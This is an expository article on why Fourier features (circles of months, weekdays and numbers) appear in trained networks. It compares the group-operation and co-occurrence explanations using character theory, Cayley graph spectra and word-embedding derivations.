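# Fourier Features in Trained Networks: Group Structure or Co-occurrence Statistics?

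## Two explanations for the same circles

A Fourier feature is a part of a neural network's internal representation that varies as a sine or cosine of an item's position in an ordered or cyclic set, such as the numbers from 0 to 112, the days of the week or the months of the year. Plotting a sine and a cosine of the same period against each other places the items of a cyclic set on a circle. Researchers have found such circles in small networks that only do modular arithmetic and in large language models that learned from ordinary text. One explanation is that the network learned the structure of a mathematical group because its task was to compute with that group. The other is that the network compressed statistics about which items appear together, and that these statistics look the same from every point of the cycle.

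### Embeddings and the clock face

A language model first replaces each token (a word or piece of a word) with an embedding, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. We can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. Training adjusts the embeddings, and each later layer of the network transforms them. A word's "representation" at a given layer is its list of numbers at that layer.

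Researchers can't plot a thousand dimensions directly, so they project the points onto a few directions, usually with principal component analysis. The first principal component is the direction along which the points spread out most. The second is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and later components follow the same rule. A flat plot shows only two components, and researchers have to choose which two. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) usually saw their clearest circles in the second and third components, because the first tracked the strength of the signal.

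The twelve months fit on a clock face, with January at one o'clock and December at twelve. If we number the months m = 1 to 12, each month's height above the centre is cos(2πm/12) and its distance to the right is sin(2πm/12). These coordinates are two Fourier features of frequency 1, because the months go round the circle once per year. At frequency k, the coordinates are cos(2πkm/12) and sin(2πkm/12), and the months go round k times. The period, or number of months per turn, is 12/k.

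With k = 2 the hand moves 60 degrees a month, so January and July land on the same spot. With k = 5 it moves 150 degrees, so all twelve months have separate places again, but consecutive months are nearly opposite each other. Any quantity that depends on the month, such as rainfall, is a sum of such waves, so the full set of waves is called a basis. One embedding can hold several circles, each in its own pair of dimensions. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, derived month embeddings from word counts in a 17-million-token extract of Wikipedia and found two circles. The median step from one month to the next was 31 degrees on one circle and 66 on the other, compared with the ideal 30 and 60.

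### Addition on a cycle, and words that appear together

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a member of the same set. The rule must be associative, so that (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c). One member must leave every other unchanged, and each member must have an inverse that undoes it.

The hours of a clock form a group under addition. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a meeting that starts at 10, lasts three hours and ends at 1. Ten plus three is 13, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). This operation is called addition modulo 12, and the group is the cyclic group of size 12. Adding 12 leaves every hour unchanged, and the inverse of 3 is 9 because they add up to 12. The group is abelian, meaning that the order in which hours are added doesn't affect the result. Weekdays work the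 same way with 7 in place of 12.

Adding March to April is meaningless, but shifts such as "four months later" can be added exactly as hours can. Once we pick a starting month, each month corresponds to one shift from it.

Circles suit this arithmetic because angles wrap round without any extra step. Ten o'clock is at 300 degrees and three hours is 90 degrees. Their sum, 390 degrees, is the same direction as 30 degrees, which is one o'clock. Other frequencies work too. At k = 5, the number 10 is at 1,500 degrees, or 60 after removing the full turns, and 3 is at 450 degrees, or 90. The sum is 150 degrees, which is the angle for 1.

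Two words co-occur when both appear in the same short stretch of text, called the context window, regardless of any arithmetic relation between them. Common words co-occur with nearly everything, so researchers compare the count with the count expected by chance. Suppose January and February each appear in one window in a thousand. If the two words were independent, one window in a million would contain both. If five windows in a million contain both, the pair co-occurs at five times the chance rate.

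Month names co-occur in a regular pattern. January appears more often with February and December than with August, as Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) note in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. January and February also co-occur about as often as November and December do. If co-occurrence depended only on the number of months between two names, each month's row in the table of scores would contain the same values as January's, shifted to start at that month.

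### Two observations and two explanations

The observation from small networks goes back to work such as *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the architecture behind most language models, to add modulo 113. The network received the numbers as bare symbols, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. After training, its embeddings consisted mainly of sines and cosines at a few frequencies, and it added by combining rotations.

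Engels and colleagues found months and weekdays arranged in calendar order on circles inside the language models GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. These models learn by predicting the next token of general text.

The group-operation explanation is that Fourier features arise because the network had to compute a group operation. A network that represents numbers as angles can add pairs that were not in its training data, which a memorised table of answers cannot do. The transformer studied by Nanda and colleagues fits this explanation well. It trained on 30% of the possible pairs and then answered nearly all the others correctly, and deleting its main frequencies reduced its accuracy to chance. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), a two-layer network with 1,024 neurons learns addition modulo 15, and by the end of training each neuron responds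 to a single frequency.

Under the co-occurrence explanation, circles can form without an arithmetic task. Simple word-embedding methods such as word2vec learn only from how often pairs of words co-occur, and in effect they compress the table of co-occurrences by keeping its strongest patterns. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proves that these patterns are sines and cosines when the table depends only on distance around a cycle. Prieto and colleagues got a circle without using a network, by recording which month names appear in each chunk of Wikipedia text and running principal component analysis on the records.

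Storan and colleagues distinguish the two explanations by the role the group plays. Modular-addition networks are trained to compute the group operation itself. In natural text, the group acts on the concepts, for example by moving every month along by one, and the co-occurrence statistics happen to stay the same when it does. Both cases produce the same waves, which in complex form are the characters of the cyclic group.

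Each explanation is most convincing for networks trained on the kind of data it describes, and a language model is trained on both kinds. Its training text includes millions of sentences in which nearby months appear together, as well as questions such as what month comes four months after June. Its circle of months could come from the sentences, the questions, or both.

### Basis, origin and use

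Discussions of these circles often conflate three questions: which functions the features follow (basis), why training produced those features (origin), and what the network does with them, if anything (use). Finding the months in calendar order on a circle answers the question of basis, since the features are sines and cosines of position, but leaves origin and use open.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, distinguish a "reverse" question from a "forward" one. The reverse question is which circuit a trained network implements. The forward question, which starts from the training data, is why gradient descent should arrive at Fourier features. Wang, Yao and colleagues point out that training need not produce Fourier features just because they can represent modular addition. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) still described a precise theoretical explanation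 of their emergence as an open problem.

We can infer little about the source of Fourier structure from its presence in number embeddings. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of transformers, other kinds of language model and older word-embedding methods. They found the same periods in a plain list of how often each number occurs in the training text. That list involves no task and does not record which numbers appear together, so Fourier structure can arise in at least one way that neither explanation covers.

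It is just as hard to tell from the circles alone whether a model uses them. GPT-2 has the circles but cannot do the arithmetic. Engels and colleagues asked it 49 weekday questions and 144 month questions, and it got 8 and 10 right. Random guessing would get about 7 and 12 right.

When Engels and colleagues moved a day or month to a different place on its circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the models' answers to calendar arithmetic questions changed. The models therefore use the circle to identify the day or month in the calculation, but they need not calculate by rotating it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" and found that it adds 6 and 8 as ordinary decimal numbers, gets 14, and converts 14 to February. The model represents the 14 with Fourier features too, but these have periods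 such as 2, 5 and 10, and it doesn't use the twelve-month circle for the addition.

Even in a network trained only on modular addition, circular embeddings don't determine which algorithm the network runs. Zhong and colleagues described two procedures that start from the same circular embeddings. The Clock adds the two angles, while the Pizza averages the two points and finds which slice of the disc contains the midpoint. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that trained networks divide into these two types. They examined networks of both supposed types, including ones that Zhong and colleagues had released, and concluded that all of them run the same algorithm. The disagreement is about what happens after the embedding, so examining the embedding alone would not resolve it.

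If a network computes with a circle, that is some reason to suspect that the computation helped to form it. This is weak evidence, though, because the network could learn the circle from word statistics and only later come to use it. Karkada and colleagues recommend separate research programmes on how geometry arises and on how a model's parts work together to produce behaviour.

### Reading an algorithm from a picture

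This matters to anyone who infers what a network is computing from a plot of its representation. Principal components rank directions by how much the points vary along them, not by how much the computation depends on them. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a network that learned to classify its inputs in two ways, one easy and one hard, and did both perfectly on new data. The easy classification accounted for more than half of the variance in the layer just before the output, and the hard one for about 5%. A plot of the top components would show the easy one and miss the other. Similarly, a clear circle may have little to do with the task, while the network relies on a structure that accounts for less of the variance.

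The weekday data also consist of only seven points, and the researcher draws the curve that joins them into a ring. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether positions between Monday and Tuesday represent times of day in Llama-3.1-8B. Mentioning a clock time moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart. Pushing the representation along the ring barely changed the hour the model predicted. They conclude that the model has something closer to seven separate states.

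Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes are also evidence that it does not add months by rotating around the circle. December and January are neighbours on the circle like any other two consecutive months, so a model that used rotation should find "four months after November" no harder than "four months after March". Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found that Llama-3.1-8B answers every question correctly when the month's number and the offset add up to 12 or less, and that its accuracy then falls quickly as the sum grows. Decimal addition followed by conversion to a month would produce errors of that kind. Feucht and colleagues checked the intermediate step by taking month questions that the model had got wrong and copying its internal state into plain addition problems. In 63% of these trials the model then gave the correct sum, such as 30 for "twenty months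 after October". In those cases the addition had worked and the conversion had failed, so an engineer who assumed that the model added by rotation would look for the fault in the wrong place.

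## Why both explanations predict the same basis

Both explanations lead to sines and cosines because both depend on shifts, which move every item in a cycle by the same number of places. In modular addition, adding 3 shifts every number by three places. A co-occurrence table that depends only on the distance between items stays the same when all the items shift together. Mathematicians have long known how sines and cosines behave under shifts.

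### Characters and shifts

A character of an abelian group is a function χ that gives each member of the group a point on the unit circle in the complex plane and turns addition into multiplication, so that χ(x + y) = χ(x)χ(y). The characters of the cyclic group of size n are

χₖ(x) = exp(2πikx/n) = cos(2πkx/n) + i sin(2πkx/n), for k = 0, 1, …, n − 1,

where i is the square root of −1. Each character combines the two clock-face coordinates of frequency k into one complex number. Multiplying two of these numbers adds their angles, just as we add hours on a clock. At k = 0 the character equals 1 everywhere, so it is the constant character.

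An abelian group of size n has exactly n characters, as Liu and Zhou (2018) note in their survey *Eigenvalues of Cayley graphs*. The characters are orthogonal, and *Discrepancy and Eigenvalues of Cayley Graphs* (2016) uses this to show that they form a complete basis.

We can write a shift by s places as a matrix Pₛ, which replaces the value at x with the value at x + s. Applied to a character, it gives

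(Pₛχ)(x) = χ(x + s) = χ(s)χ(x).

The shift multiplies the whole list by the single number χ(s). When a matrix only multiplies a list by a number, the list is an eigenvector of the matrix and the number is its eigenvalue. Every character is therefore an eigenvector of every shift. For the seven days of the week at frequency 1, a shift of one day rotates every point by 51.4 degrees, and a shift of three days rotates every point by 154.3 degrees.

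The only lists with this property are constant multiples of the characters. Suppose that f(x + s) = c(s)f(x) for every x and s. Setting x = 0 gives f(s) = c(s)f(0), so f is a constant multiple of c. Shifting by s and then by t is the same as shifting by s + t, so c(s + t) = c(s)c(t), which makes c a character.

If a network adds s by multiplying each feature of x by a number that depends only on s, its features have to be characters, the functions that make up the Fourier basis. A network could also add in other ways.

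### Cayley graphs and the Laplacian

A Cayley graph represents a group as points and lines, with one point for each member of the group. We choose a set of steps S and draw a line from each x to x + s for every s in S. If S contains the reverse of each of its steps, the lines need no arrows. For example, the days of the week with steps of +1 and −1 form a ring of seven points.

The adjacency matrix A of a graph has a 1 wherever a line joins two points and a 0 everywhere else. For a Cayley graph of an abelian group, it is the sum of the shift matrices Pₛ for the steps in S. Each shift multiplies χ by χ(s), so the sum multiplies it by the total:

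Aχ = (Σ χ(s)) χ, where the sum runs over the steps s in S.

Bhattacharjee, Mandal and Bhattacharya (2026) prove this in *Spectral Algebras of Abelian Cayley Graphs*. When S contains both s and −s, the imaginary parts of χ(s) and χ(−s) cancel, so the eigenvalue is real. On a cycle, the two steps together contribute 2cos(2πks/n) to it.

The graph Laplacian is L = D − A, where D is a diagonal matrix that holds the number of lines at each point. Every point of a Cayley graph has |S| lines, one for each step in S. The Laplacian therefore has the same eigenvectors as A, and the eigenvalue of χ is |S| − Σ χ(s).

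This eigenvalue measures how quickly a function varies across the graph. It equals the sum of the function's squared differences across the lines, divided by the sum of its squared values at the points. The constant character doesn't vary, so its eigenvalue is 0. For the other characters of a ring, the eigenvalue is the squared straight-line distance between the character's values at neighbouring items, which lie on a circle of radius 1.

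### Tables that depend only on the difference

A co-occurrence table has scores of different sizes in place of the ones and zeros of an adjacency matrix, but the argument barely changes. Suppose that the score M(x, y) stays the same when we shift both items by the same amount. If we shift both by −x, the score becomes M(0, y − x), so it depends only on the difference y − x. Call this function the kernel C. The table is then a weighted sum of shifts, with weight C(d) on the shift by d places, and each character is an eigenvector with eigenvalue

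λₖ = Σ C(d)χₖ(d), where the sum runs over all n differences d.

These eigenvalues are the Fourier coefficients of the kernel. For a cyclic group, the table is a circulant matrix, in which each row is the row above shifted by one place. Karkada and colleagues derive the circle of months from this property of circulant matrices.

Liu and Zhou credit the general statement to László Lovász, who proved in 1975 that the formula gives the eigenvalues for any abelian group and any kernel. The theorem does not depend on whether the scores in the matrix are counts of month names in Wikipedia, the edges of a graph, or something else.

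Both explanations predict characters because only characters are eigenvectors of all the shifts. In the group-operation explanation, a feature that each addition multiplies by a number must therefore be a character. The co-occurrence table is a weighted sum of the shifts, so a method that compresses it by keeping its leading eigenvectors also finds characters.

### The seven weekdays

The days are numbered from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, and the steps are +1 and −1. At frequency 1, the cosine feature is 1 on Monday and 0.623 on both Tuesday and Sunday. The Laplacian doubles Monday's value and subtracts its neighbours' values, which gives 2 − 0.623 − 0.623, or about 0.75. On Tuesday, whose neighbours have the values 1 and −0.223, the same calculation gives 0.470, which is also about 0.75 times the starting value of 0.623, as expected for an eigenvector.

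For frequency k, the formula is 2 − 2cos(2πk/7), which gives about 0.75, 2.45 and 3.80 for k = 1, 2 and 3. Frequencies 4, 5 and 6 repeat these values in reverse order because they trace the same circles in the opposite direction. On a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are 0.87 apart at k = 1 and 1.95 apart at k = 3, which is almost the full diameter.

With steps of +2 and −2, the graph is still a single ring, but it now runs Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday and back to Monday. The eigenvectors are the same as before. Their eigenvalues are now 2.45, 3.80 and 0.75 for k = 1, 2 and 3, so the slowest wave has k = 3. At that frequency, a step of two days turns the hand by 308.6 degrees, equivalent to 51.4 degrees backwards, so days two apart sit next to each other on the circle.

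The table below gives the Laplacian eigenvalues for five step sets.

| Steps between days | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Slowest to fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 0.75 | 2.45 | 3.80 | 1, 2, 3 |
| ±2 | 2.45 | 3.80 | 0.75 | 3, 1, 2 |
| ±3 | 3.80 | 0.75 | 2.45 | 2, 3, 1 |
| ±1 and ±2 | 3.20 | 6.25 | 4.55 | 1, 3, 2 |
| ±1, ±2 and ±3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | all equal |

Barket, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Graphical Nature of Symmetries* that different choices of steps can produce markedly different graphs of the same group. For an abelian group, the characters are the same for every choice, so we can't tell which days were neighbours if we know only that a representation consists of sines and cosines. We can recover the step set or kernel exactly from the eigenvalues at every frequency by inverting the Fourier transform.

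The same calculation works with graded scores. In an invented example, a day scores 1 with itself, 0.5 with adjacent days, 0.2 with days two away and 0.1 with days three away. The eigenvalues of this table are about 1.35, 0.54 and 0.30 for k = 1, 2 and 3. The slowest wave has the largest eigenvalue because these are eigenvalues of the table itself rather than of a Laplacian.

If we rearrange the scores so that days two apart get 0.5, days three apart get 0.2 and adjacent days get 0.1, frequency 3 becomes the strongest, with eigenvalue 1.35. A compression that kept only one circle would now place days two apart next to each other, as in the ±2 ring. Changing the score of each day with itself would shift all the eigenvalues equally, without changing their order.

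### What symmetry leaves open

Symmetry determines which waves are available. Their strengths depend on the kernel, so the kernel determines which frequencies an embedding keeps when it has too few dimensions for all of them. A larger kernel eigenvalue also gives a wider circle in a word embedding.

The group structure alone often can't rank the frequencies. If we multiply every weekday's number by 2, modulo 7, all the sums remain correct, because 2x + 2y = 2(x + y), but days that were one apart are now two apart and the frequencies have changed places. For any prime size, including the 113 that Nanda and colleagues used, multiplying by a suitable number can turn any non-constant frequency into any other non-constant one. If a network trained on such a group uses some frequencies more than others, something besides the group must determine which ones, such as the network's random starting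 weights.

When a cyclic group's size is not prime, its structure distinguishes some frequencies from others. For the twelve months, multiplying the month numbers by 5 modulo 12 exchanges frequencies 1 and 5, but no relabelling that preserves addition exchanges frequencies 1 and 6. Frequency 6 alternates between +1 and −1 from month to month and has no sine partner, so it occupies a line instead of a circle.

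Symmetry also does not fix the phase of each circle. The sine and cosine of a given frequency have the same eigenvalue, so any rotated pair, such as cos(2πkx/n + φ) and sin(2πkx/n + φ), works equally well as a basis. Monday can therefore appear at any angle, and the week can run clockwise or anticlockwise. Storan and colleagues therefore align each plane with its predicted circle before comparing the two. They also prove that the choice of starting item does not affect the embeddings. On a cycle, starting from March instead of January only rotates each predicted circle.

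In the ideal case, the two eigenvalues in a pair are equal, so the shape is a true circle. Real counts never depend on distance alone, and small departures from this symmetry can make the eigenvalues unequal and stretch the circle into an ellipse.

### When frequencies tie

The theorem guarantees that the characters are eigenvectors, but the matrix can have others. If two characters share an eigenvalue (a degeneracy), any mixture of them is also an eigenvector. The sine and cosine of one frequency always share an eigenvalue, which is harmless because their mixtures are waves of the same frequency. Degeneracies between different frequencies are more serious because the mixtures contain more than one frequency.

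The extreme case is the complete graph, in which a line joins every pair of items. To find its eigenvalues, we need the sum of a non-constant character χ over the whole group, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues show is zero. Since χ is not constant, there is some h for which χ(h) is not 1. Adding h to every member of the group only reorders the terms, so the sum stays the same. But it also multiplies the sum by χ(h), so the sum must be zero.

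The step set of the complete graph contains every element except 0. A non-constant character χ sums to 0 over the whole group, and χ(0) = 1, so Σ χ(s) over the step set is −1. The Laplacian eigenvalue is therefore (n − 1) + 1 = n for every non-constant character, which gives the row of sevens in the weekday table.

When all the frequencies are tied, any list of values that adds up to zero is an eigenvector. A list with +1 on Monday, −1 on Tuesday and 0 on the other days qualifies just as a cosine does. The same is true of a table in which every pair of different items has the same score. Although such a table is perfectly symmetric, compressing it gives no reason to expect circles, and in practice random noise in the counts would determine which patterns rank highest. This matters for modular addition because a complete addition table pairs each input number with every other equally often.

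Partial ties also occur. If we connect the twelve months by steps of ±2, the graph splits into two rings of six months each. The number of zero eigenvalues of a Laplacian equals the number of separate pieces, as Barket and colleagues note, and here the constant character and frequency 6 both have eigenvalue 0. Frequencies 1 and 5 also tie, because the graph doesn't relate positions in one ring to positions in the other.

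Another case is an abelian group with no circles, the group of three on/off switches, whose graph has a step for flipping each switch. Its characters take only the values +1 and −1. Liu and Zhou's formula for such graphs gives Laplacian eigenvalues of 0, 2, 4 and 6, which belong to one, three, three and one characters respectively. The three characters that each track a single switch share the eigenvalue 2. A compression that kept the three-dimensional space they span could use any set of axes within it, so one dimension of the result need not correspond to one switch.

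### Groups in which order matters

In a non-abelian group, the result of combining two members can depend on their order. One example is the group of symmetries of an equilateral triangle, which has three rotations (counting the one that leaves the triangle unchanged) and three reflections. Rotating the triangle by 120 degrees and then reflecting it gives a different result from reflecting it first.

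Characters in the sense used so far aren't enough for such a group, because ordinary numbers give the same product in either order, so we have to represent its members by matrices. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each member g so that ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h), and an irreducible representation, or irrep, is one that we can't split into smaller ones. The irreps of an abelian group are its characters, which assign a single number to each member. Storan and colleagues refer readers to *Group Representations in Probability and Statistics* (Diaconis, 1988) for the theory behind irreps.

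The triangle group has two irreps whose values are single numbers and one whose values are 2 × 2 matrices, for a total of 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 entries. Each entry is a function of g, so it gives a list of six values, one per group element. These six lists form a basis, as the characters do for a cycle.

László Babai extended Lovász's eigenvalue result to all finite groups in 1979. Storan and colleagues give the eigenvectors explicitly for word statistics invariant under a group. For each irrep ρ, they sum the matrices ρ(g), weighted by the kernel's values C(g), to get one small matrix. If u is an eigenvector of that matrix, each entry of ρ(g)u, listed over all g, is an eigenvector of the full table. The eigenvectors are therefore built from the entries of the irreps' matrices, and the kernel determines how to mix the columns within each irrep.

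For the triangle, let the steps be the rotations by 120 degrees in each direction and one of the reflections. In the 2 × 2 irrep, the two rotation matrices add up to −1 times the identity. The reflection matrix has eigenvalue +1 along its mirror line and −1 across it, so the small matrix has eigenvalues 0 and −2. Replacing the reflection with one of the other two leaves these eigenvalues unchanged but turns the mirror line, and u turns with it. The eigenvectors of the full graph therefore become different mixtures of the same four entries. This can't happen on a cycle, because each irrep has only one entry.

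If the steps are instead all three reflections and no rotations, the three matrices sum to zero, so the small matrix is zero. All four entries then tie, and the mixture is arbitrary. More generally, Storan and colleagues show that an irrep of d × d matrices makes at least d² eigenvectors tie whenever the kernel has the same value for all members that are equivalent up to a change of viewpoint, as the three reflections are.

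The theory also applies to the 24 major and minor chords of Western music, whose non-abelian symmetry combines transposition with inversion. In each plane that comes from a 2 × 2 irrep, the theory predicts that the twelve major chords lie on one circle and the twelve minor chords on another of the same size. Symmetry fixes the spacing within each circle, but how far one circle is rotated relative to the other depends on how often the chords occur together in the music.

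## What the co-occurrence explanation derives and predicts

A table of scores that depend only on distance has sines and cosines as its eigenvectors. To account for the circles in a word embedding, we also need to explain why training on text would find those eigenvectors and why the scores for months would depend only on distance. Karkada and colleagues address both questions and derive formulas for where each month or year should lie.

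### The table that word embeddings compress

Let Pᵢ be the probability of word i and Pᵢⱼ the probability that words i and j appear in the same context window. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M* has the entries

M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

The numerator is the actual co-occurrence probability minus the chance probability, and the denominator is their average. A pair of words that co-occurs at the chance rate scores 0. A pair that co-occurs at five times the chance rate, like January and February in the earlier example, scores 2 × (5 − 1)/(5 + 1), or about 1.33. A pair that never co-occurs scores −2, and no pair can score more than 2.

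An older measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ). For a pair at 1.5 times the chance rate, M* is 0.400 and PMI is 0.405. The two measures differ much more for rare pairs. PMI falls to minus infinity for words that never co-occur, so a least-squares fit to PMI gives rare pairs too much weight.

Word2vec gives each word a vector. Training raises the inner product of two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates) when their words co-occur, and lowers it for pairs drawn at random. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that the best inner products are the PMI scores if the vectors have unlimited dimensions. In practice the vectors have far fewer dimensions than there are words, so their inner products can only approximate the PMI scores. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada,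 Simon and colleagues, 2025) derives which approximation a close relative of word2vec learns.

They replaced word2vec's loss function with its fourth-order Taylor approximation around zero. For a pair of words whose vectors have inner product q, the approximate loss is

Pᵢⱼ(q²/4 − q) + PᵢPⱼ(q²/4 + q).

Completing the square turns this into ¼(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)(q − M*ᵢⱼ)² plus a constant, so the best inner product for each pair is its entry in M*. The factor in front varies by pair. If training reweights the pairs to make this factor constant, the total loss is proportional to the squared difference between M* and the table of inner products.

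The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem then gives the best embedding in d dimensions, which uses the d eigenvectors of M* with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. An eigenvector φ with eigenvalue λ gives word i the coordinate √λ φ(i). The square root is there because an inner product multiplies one coordinate from each word, which gives a factor of λ. Rotating all the vectors together leaves their inner products unchanged, so the solution is fixed only up to a rotation.

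The constant factor is a restriction, since no general formula is known for arbitrary weights. It gives less weight to common words, which word2vec also does by skipping some of their occurrences. When Karkada and colleagues trained both methods on Wikipedia for the 2025 paper, the two learned similar features and did about equally well on standard tests.

### From distances to circles

The assumption about text is translation symmetry. In their 2026 paper, Karkada and colleagues give each item a position x between −1 and 1 and assume that

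Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ × (a function of the distance between i and j).

The months don't have to be equally common, because PᵢPⱼ accounts for how often each one appears. So M*ᵢⱼ is also a function of distance alone, and that function is the kernel C.

The embedding compresses the table for a vocabulary of thousands of words, only twelve of which are months. Suppose for now that M* has no negative eigenvalues and the embedding has at least as many dimensions as M* has non-zero eigenvalues. The inner products then reproduce M* exactly, including the 12 × 12 block for the months. Principal component analysis subtracts the average month and finds the eigenvectors of what remains. Because the block is circulant, its eigenvectors are sines and cosines, and subtracting the average removes only the constant one.

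This gives Proposition 1 of the 2026 paper. For n items at equal intervals around a cycle, the embedding of item m has the coordinates

√(2λₖ/n) cos(2πkm/n) and √(2λₖ/n) sin(2πkm/n)

for each frequency k, where λₖ is the kernel's Fourier coefficient. Each frequency therefore gives a circle of radius √(2λₖ/n). The exception is the alternating wave that exists when n is even, which has no sine partner. For the invented weekday scores in the previous section, the eigenvalues were about 1.35, 0.54 and 0.30, so the three circles have radii of about 0.62, 0.39 and 0.29. The proposition also covers grids that wrap round in several directions.

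### A kernel that decays exponentially

We need a formula for the kernel to predict the radii without a separate count for every distance. Karkada and colleagues use exp(−distance/σ), which fits their counts for months and years well. A larger σ means that co-occurrence falls off more slowly. The whole cycle has length 2, so months half a year apart are at distance 1. April is three months after one January and nine months before the next, so the kernel on a cycle sums the contributions from every repetition.

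A wave of frequency k turns through ω = πk radians per unit of distance. When the set is large, its squared amplitude is

2σ / (1 + σ²ω²).

Here the squared amplitude is the eigenvalue, rescaled so that it approaches a fixed value as the number of items grows. With σ = 1, the first three frequencies have squared amplitudes of about 0.184, 0.049 and 0.022. For twelve items, the finite version of the formula gives 0.189, 0.054 and 0.028.

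In the large-set case, frequency 1 accounts for about 59% of the variance, frequency 2 for 16% and frequency 3 for 7%. Each frequency's variance is split equally between two components, so the first two principal components are the sine and cosine of frequency 1, and a two-dimensional plot shows a circle. The third component comes from frequency 2 and completes two cycles a year. It might be high in January and July and low in April and October, which bends the circle into a saddle. Higher frequencies add finer ripples.

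Frequency 2 never disappears under an exponential kernel, however slowly the kernel decays. As σ grows, its squared amplitude falls towards a quarter of frequency 1's, so its circle always has more than half the radius of frequency 1's circle. As σ shrinks towards zero, the frequencies become nearly equal in strength. A single-cosine kernel would produce only one circle.

### Sequences with ends

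Historical years don't wrap around, so their table isn't circulant and Proposition 1 doesn't apply. Karkada and colleagues solve this case for the exponential kernel by treating the years as a continuous line. The operator 1 − σ²(d²/dx²) turns exp(−|x|/σ) into a spike at zero, so it undoes the kernel's averaging. An eigenfunction of the kernel must therefore satisfy a differential equation whose solutions are waves, plus a constant that keeps their average at zero.

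The two ends determine which waves fit. Sine waves must satisfy tan ω = −σω, and cosine waves must satisfy tan ω = ω/(1 + σ(1 + σ)ω²). The formula for the squared amplitude is the same as on a cycle, but the number of turns is no longer an integer. The table compares the two cases for σ = 1.

| Component | Turns, cycle | Squared amplitude, cycle | Turns, open sequence | Squared amplitude, open sequence |
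|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.184 | 0.65 | 0.391 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.184 | 1.05 | 0.170 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.049 | 1.56 | 0.080 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.049 | 2.02 | 0.048 |

The components of an open sequence each have a different frequency, unlike the sine and cosine pairs on a cycle. The first is a sine wave that makes about two-thirds of a turn from the earliest year to the latest, and the second is a cosine that makes slightly more than one. Plotting one against the other gives a horseshoe. The ends of the sequence fix the phase of these waves, whereas on a cycle we could choose it.

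Waves of several frequencies also make it easy to recover an item's position with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the coordinates. The probe can approximate the straight line f(x) = x with the first terms of the line's Fourier series. For an evenly spaced cyclic set whose slow waves are the strongest, Karkada and colleagues prove that a probe using the first R circles has a squared error of at most about 0.61/R of the variance in position. With ten circles, the bound is about 6%. Accurate linear probing of dates is therefore not evidence that the embedding has a separate direction for time.

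### The season as a hidden variable

So far, the circle of months has depended on the scores between months, but many other words also vary with the season. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse holds for "beach". Karkada and colleagues therefore propose a model in which the time of year is a latent variable, meaning that it affects which words appear but isn't recorded directly in the counts. In this model, the circle reflects the seasonality of much of the vocabulary.

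In the model, each seasonal word i has a time of year tᵢ when it is most common. At time t its probability is

P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g peaks at zero and averages to zero over the year. The model assumes that two words occur independently of each other once we know the time of year. Multiplying their probabilities and averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)),

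where K(Δ) is the average of g(u)g(u + Δ) over the year. The terms that contain g only once vanish because g averages to zero. Co-occurrence now depends only on the difference in season, so translation symmetry follows from the model and no longer has to be a separate assumption.

For example, let g be a cosine with amplitude 0.8, so that "ski" is 1.8 times as common as usual at its peak and 0.2 times as common six months later. K is then a cosine with amplitude 0.32. Two words that peak at the same time of year co-occur at 1.32 times the chance rate, words that peak three months apart at the chance rate, and words that peak six months apart at 0.68 times the chance rate.

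This version also explains why the circle should survive damage to the counts between months. Each eigenvalue comes from a sum over all the seasonal words, so with N words spread evenly through the year, the eigenvalues and the gaps between them grow in proportion to N. With 1,000 words and the cosine above, the PMI table has an eigenvalue of about 164 for frequency 1, and the nearest eigenvalue of any other frequency is about 1.5.

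Suppose we set every score between two months to zero. This changes 144 of the table's million entries, and the largest eigenvalue of the change is about 2. By Weyl's theorem, no eigenvalue can move by more than that. By the Davis–Kahan theorem, the eigenvectors can turn by at most roughly the size of the change divided by the eigenvalue gap, a ratio of about 1 in 80 here. January's position still depends on its scores with 988 of the 1,000 words. The argument holds for an embedding with a fixed number of dimensions, so it doesn't require the very large embedding that Proposition 1 assumes.

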